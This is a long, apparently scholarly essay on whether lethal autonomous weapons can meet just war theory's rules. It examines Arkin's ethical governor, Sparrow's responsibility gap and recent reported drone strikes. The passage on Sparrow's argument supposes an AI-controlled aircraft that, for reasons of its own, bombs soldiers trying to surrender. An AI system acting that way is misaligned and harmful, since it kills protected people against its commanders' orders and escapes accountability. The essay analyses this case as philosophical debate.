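# Can lethal autonomous weapons satisfy just war theory?

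## What does just war theory require of a weapon that selects its own targets?

Just war theory is the branch of moral philosophy about when people may go to war and what they may do while fighting. Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, places it between realism and pacifism. Realists doubt that morality applies much to war, and pacifists think war is always or nearly always wrong. Just war theorists think some wars are permissible, but many ways of fighting are wrong even in those wars.

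A lethal autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that armed forces are already developing and using such weapons, and that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on how to define them. The philosophical debate is older. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks software could make these weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks nobody could fairly be held responsible for their wrongful killings, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, thinks lawful killing requires human judgment. The three rely on different parts of just war theory, and they do not all mean the same thing by "autonomous".

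### Going to war and fighting it

Just war theory has two parts. Jus ad bellum governs the decision to go to war. It requires a just cause (such as resisting an invasion), a right intention, a legitimate authority, a reasonable prospect of success and no less harmful way to achieve the aim. Jus in bello governs conduct during the war. Good results are not enough to satisfy either part. The philosopher Thomas Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause.

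One worry about autonomous weapons is that a government may go to war more readily if it risks none of its own soldiers. But Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, points out that remotely piloted drones and other ways of killing from a distance raise the same worry. He argues that if autonomy itself makes a moral difference, the difference must lie in jus in bello, which has three main rules.

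Distinction, which philosophers often call discrimination, requires that attacks be aimed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel. An enemy may treat the bus as a military objective while it carries them, but not after it returns to purely civilian use, even though its shape and engine heat are the same. A tank or a warship is an easier case because it is military by nature. Soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds have put them out of the fight, are *hors de combat* and also protected from attack. Sparrow notes that a gravely wounded soldier who has had no chance to surrender can look very much like one lying in ambush.

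Proportionality requires that the civilian harm expected from an attack not be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Suppose two enemy positions each stand beside an occupied apartment block. One is a lone mortar that is nearly out of shells, and the other is the headquarters of an offensive. Even if an attacker expects the same bomb to kill the same number of civilians in either place, the strike could be excessive against the mortar and permissible against the headquarters. So no fixed number of civilian deaths marks the limit. According to Sparrow, whether a strike is proportionate depends partly on what destroying the target would achieve, what other weapons and methods the attacker has, and whether another chance to strike is likely.

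Military necessity permits force only so far as a legitimate military purpose requires it. Suppose a commander has to keep an enemy column from crossing a river tonight. Destroying the empty bridge would do this as surely as bombing the column, and at no greater risk to the commander's own troops. Bombing the column would then violate necessity, because it would kill soldiers unnecessarily. Necessity is treated separately from proportionality because it can rule out an attack even when no civilians are at risk.

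### The moral theory and the law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the treaty and customary law that regulates armed conflict, contains versions of these rules. Its central treaties include the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocol I. The moral theory and the law have developed closely together. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, traces modern analytical work on just war theory to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which defended key tenets of the laws of war on moral grounds.

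Legal and moral requirements are still different, because a state's legal obligations depend partly on which treaties it has joined, while a civilian's moral claim not to be bombed does not. Turkey, for instance, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and its delegate told the UN talks on 4 September 2026 that Turkey read the obligations in the text under discussion in that light, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

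A killing can also be lawful but morally wrong. The law gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill each other. Walzer defended that equality, but revisionist philosophers led by Jeff McMahan reject it. They argue that an aggressor's soldiers wrong the defenders they kill, however carefully they follow the rules. Frowe (2021), in *The ethics of war*, counts among the field's key debates whether people fighting an unjust war can satisfy the conditions of jus in bello at all. The dispute applies to machines and people alike. If McMahan is right, an aggressor wrongs the defenders it kills whether it uses autonomous weapons or infantry, even if they follow the rules perfectly.

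A weapon could pass every specific legal test and still be open to a moral objection. International humanitarian law (IHL) itself leaves some room for such objections. Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), repeats this long-standing formula.

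### Does someone have to be answerable?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that accountability should be added to the usual jus in bello rules. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. Physically causing a death is not enough to make a person or machine responsible in this sense.

Sparrow offers two ways to understand the condition that someone must be responsible for an attack. It may be one more requirement of jus in bello, part of the minimum respect a fighting force owes its enemies. In that case, a weapon could strike only legitimate targets, cause no excessive harm, and still break a rule. Or it may be a precondition for applying jus in bello at all. An instruction to attack only combatants must be addressed to someone, so if no one is responsible for an attack, no one has violated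 distinction, even if the attack kills many civilians.

The second reading is harder to dismiss, since states already accept much of it. According to the GGE's draft, IHL imposes its obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". But the diplomats assumed that there will always be a responsible human to carry the obligation, and Sparrow doubts this for sufficiently advanced weapons.

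Sparrow objects to weapons that *typically* leave no one to hold responsible for the deaths they cause. He does not require someone to blame for every death, because accidents happen in war and a few blameless deaths do not make a way of fighting unjust. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, still reject this responsibility condition as the decisive test. They argue that the crucial question is whether the machines redistribute the risks of war fairly.

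### Three meanings of "autonomous"

States discuss these weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty framework to which the GGE belongs. The group's December 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage (that is, attack) a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. This functional definition depends on what the system can do, so the system need not think, understand or have a will to qualify. It still qualifies if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand, for example "radars of this type", or if it can be used merely to destroy equipment.

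*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, notes that the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' purpose. A system meets the definition if it selects which objects to attack within a category of targets. The chair distinguished this from cases where military personnel have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

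Asaro calls a weapon autonomous if it can target and begin to use potentially lethal force with no person directly supervising it or directly involved in the decision to kill. A Predator drone can take off, land and hold an orbit by itself, but it is not autonomous in this sense, because human operators control every decision to target and fire.

Asaro's definition and the GGE's classify most weapons the same way. They might differ on a gun that fires by itself while an operator watches a screen and has a veto but never uses it. The gun fits the GGE's wording because it has selected and engaged a target without intervention. It seems to fall outside Asaro's definition because the operator directly supervises it. But Asaro elsewhere asks for a specific and deliberate human decision, and an operator who only watches has arguably not made one.

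Sparrow's 2007 idea of autonomy was far more demanding. He was concerned with machines that act on reasons of their own. Their actions would respond to internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and they would revise their beliefs as they learned from experience. Nobody could fully predict what they would do, though their actions would not be random. He set aside "fire and forget" weapons, which steer themselves or pursue a target after launch, because he thought they raised no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons.

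A munition that searches for air defences can be autonomous under the GGE's and Asaro's definitions but not under Sparrow's. Sparrow describes one that the US Air Force was then planning, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. It was to search 33 square miles with laser radar, identify missile launchers or armoured vehicles, choose among three configurations of its warhead, and attack. Suppose an officer launches something like it over a desert, with software that matches sensor readings against stored descriptions of radars and does not learn in flight. It finds and destroys a radar that nobody on the officer's side knew about. The munition meets the GGE's definition because no operator intervened, and it meets Asaro's because no person considered that radar or the crew beside it. It falls far short of Sparrow's because it has no ends of its own and its designers could have said in advance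 what kind of object it would hit.

An argument about one sort of autonomy may therefore not apply to another. Asaro's objection applies directly to this munition. Sparrow's argument about responsibility does not, because the officer seems as answerable for the strike as one who orders artillery fire, and Sparrow accepts that comparison for existing weapons. His wording in 2007 blurs the point. He writes that autonomous weapons differ from existing ones in their capacity to choose their own targets, yet he also describes a Boeing cruise missile that could already choose a target on reaching its area of operations, so he must mean "choose" in some richer sense. By 2016 he himself suspected that the responsibility argument depended on a more demanding notion of autonomy, and that some weapons then in early development would have no agency at all.

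In that later article he used an intermediate definition. He pictured a spectrum with landmines at one end and human beings at the other, and counted a weapon as autonomous if it chooses targets without human oversight and is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. The uncertainty condition helps him exclude merely automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range. The GGE's definition has no such condition, so it includes simpler machines.

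### What better technology could and could not fix

Some objections to autonomous weapons are contingent on how well the machines perform. If a weapon cannot tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, nobody should send it into a city to look for gunmen. Better sensors and software might remove that objection, and so might giving the weapon a narrower task. Sparrow thinks critics have underrated the second option. Submarine warfare involves few civilian objects, and in air combat or attacks on air defences, military systems are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones. He still sees serious difficulty in recognising an enemy who has surrendered or can no longer fight, but he concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

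A contingent objection can still be strong enough to support a ban. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and one of its main reasons is that it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. Evidence could, in theory, overturn that judgment about risk.

Other objections apply however well the machine performs. Asaro would refuse to let a machine decide to kill even if it made measurably fewer mistakes than soldiers do. If the machine really would kill fewer civilians, this refusal could lead to more deaths. Asaro's answer is to use the technology to advise a human, who then decides. How much of the benefit this would preserve is partly an empirical question, but it would probably preserve the least where decisions have to be made in seconds or where radio contact fails.

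Sparrow's worry about responsibility does not fit neatly into either group, because technical progress makes it worse. The more a machine acts on its own reasons, the less fair it seems to blame its programmer or commander. The machine itself could take the blame only if it were a full moral person, and Sparrow remarks that we should then care about its death in battle as much as a soldier's.

His later objection, from respect, is an in-principle objection in a more ordinary sense. It builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, a person who attacks another must treat the victim as a person. When an autonomous weapon picks the target, Sparrow suggests, no one seems to decide that this individual should die. But he acknowledges that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know who is there either, and that accepted thinking about jus in bello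 has not ruled out cruise missiles. He therefore relies heavily on public revulsion at the idea of robots licensed to kill, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment is partly a matter of shared convention, as it is with the handling of enemy corpses. This makes the objection independent of the machine's accuracy but dependent on attitudes that can change. If people got used to these weapons, the objection would lose much of its force even if the weapons had not improved.

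## Could software keep a weapon within the rules of distinction and proportionality?

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has worked out in unusual detail how better technology might meet the contingent objections. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that he does not expect an autonomous system to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", but is convinced that such systems can behave more ethically than human soldiers. If they did, fewer civilians would die. He thinks this makes the goal worth pursuing even if the machines sometimes kill wrongly.

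### The comparison with soldiers

Arkin's main reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to find out whether the figure in a doorway is armed may die, but a commander can order a robot to wait or move closer and risk only a machine. Robots may also have better sensors than people, such as radar that works through walls, and they need not feel fear or anger. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. He notes that this is believed to have contributed to an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

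Some of these advantages do not require autonomy. A pilot who flies a drone from Nevada is not in danger either, and a human can also use better sensors. But Arkin argues that killing from far away lets people avoid thinking of the dead as human.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Seventeen percent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to mistreat noncombatants.

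These figures show that human soldiers do not set a very high standard, but they are much weaker evidence about targeting. Kicking someone is different from deciding to open fire, and none of the findings Arkin quotes gives the rate at which soldiers shot the wrong person. Renic and Schwarz, two critics of autonomous weapons, report in a note in *Crimes of Dispassion* that human misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. That figure is more relevant, and it supports Arkin if machines can identify people better, but a calm machine with poor recognition software would make the same mistake. The survey's figures on reporting comrades best support another of his proposals, that robots could monitor the conduct of human troops, which they could do unarmed.

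Many people also want more from a robot than Arkin's standard. Arkin's final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes an online survey in which 66% of participants wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so the survey does not represent the general public. Military respondents and policymakers were more likely than the others to favour equal standards.

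### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's group published a prototype of the necessary software in 2009. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor intercepts actions proposed by the robot's other software before they reach the weapons. It can allow an attack, change the weapon or firing position, or block the attack.

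First, the recognition software assigns each possible target a category, such as "combatant", and a certainty score. Each category has a threshold, fixed before the mission. If the score is below the threshold, the robot may not fire, though it could move to get a better look.

The governor then turns the available information into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or close to a hospital. It checks these against coded prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on the use of force in a given mission. The obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", come only from the rules of engagement. Changing the coded laws of war requires two-key permission, while the rules of engagement can change with every mission.

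The governor first checks the prohibitions and blocks any attack that would break one. If the attack would break none, the governor allows it only if at least one obligation requires it, so it will not fire on a target merely because the target is lawful. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason so that the robot or a human commander can plan something else.

If an attack passes both checks, the governor calculates proportionality. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and considers every release position from which that weapon would destroy it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, then chooses the remaining one with the lowest estimated "carnage". Arkin's group used this term for a total that covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly troops and the enemy.

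Finally, the governor looks up whether that amount of harm is acceptable. The prototype's table ranks the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

### One attack, with invented numbers

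Suppose an armed drone detects what looks like an enemy ammunition lorry at the edge of a town. The recognition software identifies it with 93% confidence, above the 90% threshold, so the lorry is eligible. It is inside the permitted area, no prohibition applies to attacking it there, and the mission's rules require attacks on supply vehicles. Its military necessity is level 2. For simplicity, let carnage mean only expected civilian deaths, with "low" meaning up to one death and "medium" meaning more than one and up to five.

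| Weapon and release position | Expected civilian deaths | Result at necessity level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, position A | 3, and damage to a clinic | Discarded, breaks a prohibition |
| Bomb, position B | 4 | Worse than C |
| Bomb, position C | 2 | Best for the bomb, but too high |
| Missile, position D | 0.6 | Worse than E |
| Missile, position E | 0.2 | Permitted |

The governor starts with the bomb because it is the more effective weapon. The bomb's best position is C, but the two deaths expected from there count as medium damage, which level 2 forbids. The governor therefore moves on to the missile and fires it from position E.

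If the lorry's necessity rises to level 3 and nothing else changes, medium damage is acceptable, so the governor drops the bomb from position C. It never tests the missile, which would have caused a tenth as many expected deaths. Arkin's group said they aimed to search across weapons and positions for the least collateral damage, but their published procedure stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position. A programmer could easily make it compare every weapon before choosing. The flaw still matters, because IHL requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians even when an attack would be proportionate without them.

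### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group tried the governor on a simulated armed aircraft. They set the aircraft's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to restrain. In one scenario, enemy troops had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark and attacks near cultural landmarks were prohibited.

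In another scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building. It found one that spared both, although the bomb could still kill the people in the taxi.

These runs showed that the program could apply the rules its designers had given it. They did not test whether it could recognise an enemy, because both scenarios began with the enemy correctly identified. The blast radii and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical. The group did not put soldiers through the same scenarios, so the runs could not show that the software behaved more ethically than people.

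The governor applied the cemetery rule literally and blocked the attack because of where the troops were standing. If they had held the funeral in an open field, the rule would not have applied, and the safety of any civilian mourners would have depended on the collateral damage estimate.

### What the design takes for granted

The governor relies on identifying targets accurately, which Arkin's group acknowledged was a major assumption. Arkin lists target discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining", along with turning the laws of war into rules a machine can use.

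High accuracy may not be enough when most of the people nearby are civilians. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. In a town where 20 of 1,000 people are fighters, it will flag 19 of the fighters but also 49 of the 980 civilians, so 72% of the people it flags will be civilians. If the numbers were reversed, as they might be in a trench system, it would flag 931 fighters and one civilian. A good certainty score would account for the proportion of fighters, but then few people in the town would score above a strict threshold, and the weapon would rarely fire. Arkin could accept that, but a commander who needed the weapon to be useful might prefer to lower the threshold.

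In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) replies that critics who say autonomous weapons cannot distinguish targets misunderstand what the law requires, define the weapons too broadly, and overlook how militaries are developing and deploying them. This is a fair complaint about claims that cover all autonomous weapons, since distinction is much easier in some tasks, such as Sparrow's example of submarine warfare. But it does not help the case for a weapon meant to find fighters in a town, the kind of place where Arkin's comparison with infantry is most interesting.

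The search over weapons and positions finds a less harmful way to carry out an attack, but even the least harmful way may be disproportionate. Only the table deals with this, and people have to fill it in by deciding how much a lorry is worth and how many deaths count as "low". At necessity level 5, the prototype's table permits every category of damage, so the governor would never block an attack as disproportionate, however high its estimate of civilian deaths.

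The value of a target also changes. If the enemy calls off an offensive at noon, its headquarters may be worth much less at one o'clock, but the governor will keep using the morning's value until someone corrects it. The governor also runs only while someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility, a matter Arkin assigns to a separate "responsibility advisor". Much of the moral judgment therefore happens before launch. Yet the ICRC (2026) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. Tight limits on the area and duration of a mission would improve the user's guess.

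The governor is still useful, because adding it to a weapon that would otherwise attack everything it identified can only make that weapon more restrained. The claim that a weapon with a governor would be more ethical than a soldier is much stronger, and it depends mostly on parts of the system that the prototype did not include.

### Killing without passion

Even if the recognition problem were solved, Renic and Schwarz would object, because they think Arkin considers only half of the history of atrocity. They agree that soldiers kill out of rage and fear, but people have also committed some of the worst atrocities calmly, by sorting others into categories and killing them systematically. In Vietnam, American forces measured progress by the number of enemy dead. This gave units a reason to kill, and the category of enemy grew until it could include anyone wearing a conical hat or ordinary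 loose clothing. Renic and Schwarz worry that autonomous weapons share some features of this systematic killing, though they say explicitly that such weapons are not morally close to genocide.

Renic and Schwarz take their account of authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Authorisation weakens restraint because people defer to an authority, and operators may defer in the same way to a machine that seems neutral and clever. Routinisation divides killing into small technical jobs, so nobody has an obvious moment at which to object. Dehumanisation turns the target into something less than a person, in this case a pattern in data. Renic and Schwarz think it also harms the people doing the killing, who lose the habit of judging for themselves.

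Arkin's side can answer that people ran the body-count system in Vietnam, and that human compassion did not stop it. People can at least inspect coded rules before a war, which they can't do with a soldier's temper. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and only carry out targeting rules that humans wrote. Renic and Schwarz call such observations "true but incomplete", because engineers program modern AI systems but also train them on data, and frequent updates make the systems hard to verify.

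The historical evidence does not settle whether removing humans from the controls would make an organisation more careless about killing. Renic and Schwarz use the recent example of the US drone programme, whose targeting standards slipped over time and whose machinery, in Barack Obama's words, "started becoming too easy". But humans piloted those drones, so the case shows only that an organisation can become careless with people at the controls.

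Their objection exposes a weakness in the governor, which enforces categories but cannot detect when they are too wide. If the recognition software labels every adult man in an area a combatant, and the mission's rules require attacks on combatants, men who are only farming can meet every identity check for a target. Many soldiers would also shoot in that situation, but some would refuse, and the governor lacks that safeguard.

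### Evidence from weapons now in use

The ideal test of Arkin's thesis would compare how often autonomous weapons and soldiers attack civilians by mistake under similar conditions. Public evidence from recent wars is far too limited for this comparison. Sari (2026) notes that militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. A good record in those places would be weak evidence that the weapons could avoid attacking civilians in towns.

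Many of the "AI drones" in Ukraine are not autonomous in the relevant sense, because a person picks the target and the drone follows it if the radio link fails. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine vision could not yet "independently distinguish targets". In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes trials of guidance modules from seven companies against moving ground targets. It reports a tenfold rise in successful hits on targets with AI guidance since the start of that year, and adds that a human still decides to strike.

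A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* in 2026 that Ukraine had sent out ten fully autonomous quadcopters about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. The drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Piloted drones later inspected the area, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* gives the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If the account is right, it shows that such drones can kill, but it is no evidence that they can follow the rule of distinction, because they were not set to tell people apart.

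The other case is a Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian investigators and military officials. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The drones in these attacks had no antennas, and the investigators found small Nvidia computers on board. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article, according to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026).

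On this account, people had sent the drone to a petrol station, and the software did not mistake a civilian for a soldier. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia was aiming such drones at civilian objects in the area as well as at military recruitment centres. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have made the attack any more lawful. An ethical governor whose prohibitions matched the law might have blocked it, but an army that wants to hit petrol stations has little reason to install one.

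On the other side, Kramer notes that some experts think weapons should eventually be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit. For an army that would otherwise use artillery, such a shell may be a better comparison than Arkin's. An autonomous weapon could be worse than a careful soldier at sparing civilians and still kill fewer of them than an artillery barrage.

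Militaries in current wars use AI much more to advise humans than to attack without them. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes reports that Israel's target list in Gaza ran to 37,000, and that some soldiers had just 20 seconds to check each target they were given. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that only some of Israel's automated tools there use AI. In the US war with Iran, American forces used AI to help generate and prioritise targets, and struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days.

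That death toll doesn't show whether the AI made things better or worse, because nobody knows how many people the same campaign would have killed without it. Supporters have no better figures, and Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence that AI systematically reduces civilian casualties poor and contested. They cite a US Defense Department claim that AI cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise, but that figure measures speed, not accuracy. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) usefully tests language models' simulated targeting decisions against legal norms, but laboratory work like this doesn't show how a drone's camera performs in smoke.

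Better evidence may be hard to collect from weapons that attack by themselves. According to Small Wars Journal, they may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could see what the drone had been trained to attack because the Russians had not encrypted its computer.

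## Who can be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly?

According to the investigators, people chose the petrol station as the target of the Zaporizhzhia strike, so it is not hard to say who was to blame. Sparrow's 2007 article considers a harder case, in which an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The aircraft attacked for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or to frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow concludes that a court could not fairly try anyone for the aircraft's attack.

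His argument has six steps, the fifth of which he leaves implicit:

1. It is wrong to use a way of fighting if there is typically nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it does, because they could neither predict nor control it.
3. The commander who sent the weapon is not responsible either, because the weapon chose its own target.
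4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Andreas Matthias had already used the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004 for the same problem with machines that learn. Sparrow's argument covers only weapons that are autonomous in his strong sense, meaning they act on reasons of their own. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly holds that a responsible agent must be autonomous, but that a system can have considerable technical autonomy without raising any question about responsibility.

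### Why someone has to answer for each death

Sparrow's first reason is respect. If nobody is responsible for the decision to kill enemy soldiers, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and why they did it. His second reason is practical. Courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone responsible for them, and armies that need not fear prosecution are likely to fight worse wars.

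After a wrongful killing, a court needs someone to punish, while a grieving family wants an explanation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper about people working with swarms of robots, distinguishes four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no public institution that explains it to citizens, or nobody aware, capable and motivated enough to prevent the harm. A rule can close one of these gaps and leave another open. If an army always jailed the officer who launched the weapon, its officers would be more careful, but the jailed officer still could not tell the family why the weapon attacked.

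### Programmer, commander, machine

Programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

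Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, which he compares to artillery, because an officer who orders artillery fire takes the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. He thinks the comparison fails for more advanced weapons because their supporters advertise them as *more* reliable than ordinary ones. If autonomy were just unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be less reliable. He concludes that an autonomous weapon must really choose what it does, so the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them. Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a weapon "could" disobey remains somewhat mysterious, though much of his argument depends on it.

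Sparrow doubts that locking up or destroying the machine would punish it. Suppose an army destroys an autonomous aircraft for a wrongful bombing, then learns that another aircraft dropped the bomb. He thinks the army punished the first aircraft only if people would feel that it had been seriously wronged. Only a machine that was a full moral person could pass this test.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that something can be too autonomous for its commander to be responsible for its actions, but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. Child soldiers make real decisions that their commanders do not control, yet they do not fully understand what they are doing and are not fit to be punished for it. His argument does not depend on their being unreliable, since a child assassin may be more likely to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He expects advanced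 weapons to reach this intermediate level of autonomy and to have great difficulty becoming autonomous enough to be held responsible.

He thinks requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem only for a time. A pilot who fires because software has marked an aircraft as hostile is relying on the software's decision. The same worry applies to soldiers who have 20 seconds to check a target a computer has suggested.

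### Blaming the commander anyway

Several replies reject step 3. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander in Sparrow's example had control because they could have left the weapon switched off. The harm was also foreseeable, since anyone who activates an autonomous weapon knows it may make errors.

Simpson and Müller use the child-soldier comparison against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. Kony wanted unjust killings, but Simpson and Müller think someone who assigns a permissible task can also be responsible for the harm that results. For example, someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent and responsible for a resulting crash.

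Sparrow's critics are right that there is no responsibility gap when an officer deploys a weapon that has not been shown to recognise surrender. But suppose an autonomous aircraft passes years of tests and flies thousands of missions without attacking anyone who has surrendered, and then massacres people who have. The officer who sent it could foresee this only in the sense that any general can foresee that some soldier will someday commit an atrocity. If a soldier does, the soldier is guilty of the crime and a careful general is not. With the aircraft there is no soldier, so Sparrow can say that the officer is responsible for taking a risk and nobody is responsible for the massacre.

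*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a different way that an AI agent can end up with no human to hold responsible. Its owner may die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind anonymous shell companies. Armies are an easier case because they can at least record who launched each weapon.

### What criminal law can reach

Courts have long dealt with people who commit crimes through others. Jain's *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016) looked for doctrines that would cover these weapons, and Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017) explains them with an example. A woman mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the law treats her as the killer. The statute of the International Criminal Court also recognises crimes committed through another person. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms,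 Automation and Accountability* (2025), the legal scholar Paola Gaeta has proposed adapting this doctrine to treat autonomous weapons as "unwitting intermediaries".

That doctrine would apply to a commander who launched the aircraft in order to kill the prisoners, but not to the commander in Sparrow's case, because it traditionally requires that the person behind the crime intended it or knew it would happen.

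Command responsibility reaches further, covering superiors who had effective control over their subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a military commander can be guilty without intending any crime. But Rethinking SLIC points out that the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a robot with no guilty mind may not have committed one. The duty to punish subordinates also makes little sense if the subordinate is a machine. Danaher asks whether a reasonable commander would have foreseen behaviour that was unprecedented.

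Lawmakers could change these rules, for instance by requiring only that the commander foresaw *some* risk. Danaher notes that this could discourage armies from using the weapons at all, which campaigners against the weapons would welcome. But the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* warns that even if the law were perfect, a guilty person could escape because inscrutable software makes it hard to prove intent or negligence.

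A state can also owe victims compensation, even if no officer is guilty of a crime. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes this responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts from the criminal responsibility of individuals. State compensation partly answers the worry in Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) that autonomous weapons will leave victims without a remedy. It does less to address Sparrow's concern about respect, because a state can pay without any person answering for the deaths.

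### Accepting responsibility in advance

Arkin would require someone to accept responsibility before the weapon is deployed. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype "responsibility advisor", a program that takes the operator through five steps. The operator logs in with a name, military number and date of training, then picks a mission that a superior has approved. The program shows the obligations to use force one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to acknowledge each one. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

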